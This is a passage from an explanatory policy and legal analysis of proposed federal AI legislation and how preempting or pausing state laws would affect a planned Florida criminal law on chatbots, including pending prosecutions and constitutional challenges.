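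Other drafts would leave states more room. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, also from March, would make AI developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would override certain state AI rules but expressly allow states to protect people more strongly than federal law does. House plans in November would also keep stronger state laws. Florida would argue that its proposed crime is a stronger protection, though a company could respond that a criminal penalty is a different kind of rule, not a stricter form of the same one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. It would override some state laws, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic considered the override wording "not precise enough"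 and would rewrite it.

### Congress after the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz told the reporters that his committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

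Democrats are due to control both chambers then, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, and any bills that haven't passed will have to be reintroduced. But Trump will still have his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A moratorium outside the budget process would also probably need 60 votes in the Senate, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so Democrats could not pass most AI bills alone even if Trump were willing to sign them.

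Supporters of a federal override mostly argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Jung (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, accepts that a federal standard will require compromise between the parties. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects many new members of Congress to want heavy regulation and hopes the threat of a veto will push them to compromise on lighter rules.

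Many Democrats are more opposed to a weak national standard than to having one at all. Klobuchar wants developers to test their models with government experts, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wants national laboratories to run the tests. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' AI commission criticised even the draft Trahan co-wrote as inadequate. The Center for American Progress (2025) accepts that Congress can override state laws in a narrow area if it provides strong protections in return. The center cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

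Republicans are divided as well. Whittaker observed in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* that many members from conservative states are reluctant to override their own legislatures, and that governors have defended their laws against the White House. In Florida, DeSantis wanted the state to pass its own AI law, while Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman from the state, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing their draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Franklin could consistently support both that draft and most of Uthmeier's plan.

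A compromise is hard to reach because industry, civil society and labour groups each want different changes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that all three groups opposed it. If the parties agree in 2027, they will most likely trade limits on state laws for federal rules on catastrophic risks, since that is what they have been negotiating. Such a deal need not affect a state criminal law on chatbots and shootings, unless the White House insists on adding its sentence about third parties.

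### A Florida law already in force

Florida may well act before Congress does. A bill passed in the spring of 2027 could take effect around the start of July. If Congress later overrode it, the Florida law would stay in the statute book, but prosecutors could not enforce it where the federal law applied.

New charges would stop, but pending cases are more complicated. Suppose Florida charges a company in December 2027, and two months later Congress passes a bill with the June draft's rule that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a prohibited law. Taking the company to trial would be enforcement, so the judge should dismiss the case even though the company broke Florida's law while it was valid.

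The Supreme Court went further in *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), which involved civil rights protesters convicted of trespass for sitting at lunch counters that refused to serve Black customers. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act while their cases were still on appeal, and the Court held 5–4 that the states could no longer punish them for seeking service that the Act now gave people a right to receive. A convicted AI company with an appeal pending would rely on *Hamm*. Florida would answer that a limit on state regulation is not a civil right. Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying what happens to existing cases.

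If the company had already lost its last appeal, it would probably not get its fine back. But it could ask the court to end a suspension or remove a court-appointed monitor, because the state would still be enforcing those penalties after the federal law took effect.

A temporary federal law would suspend Florida's statute without repealing it. The Center for American Progress distinguishes preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, from a moratorium, which only pauses it. The June draft would replace some state law but let the limits on states expire after three years. Florida could then generally enforce its statute again without reenacting it. It would have a weaker case for enforcing a statute passed during those three years, because the draft also forbids states to "establish" one. Companies would still have to plan for the end of the period, especially if Florida tried to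 prosecute them for what their chatbots had done during it.

Florida could also challenge the federal law itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to a Supreme Court rule that Congress may not bar states from legislating on a subject unless it also regulates the private actors involved. The rule comes from a 2018 decision that struck down a federal ban on state laws authorising sports betting. It would be a serious objection to a bare moratorium, which would restrict states without regulating AI companies, but it is a weaker objection to the June draft, which gives developers federal duties. Congress might also satisfy the rule by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state penalties. In the same decision, the Court explained that a law protecting airlines from state rules on fares was valid for that kind of reason.
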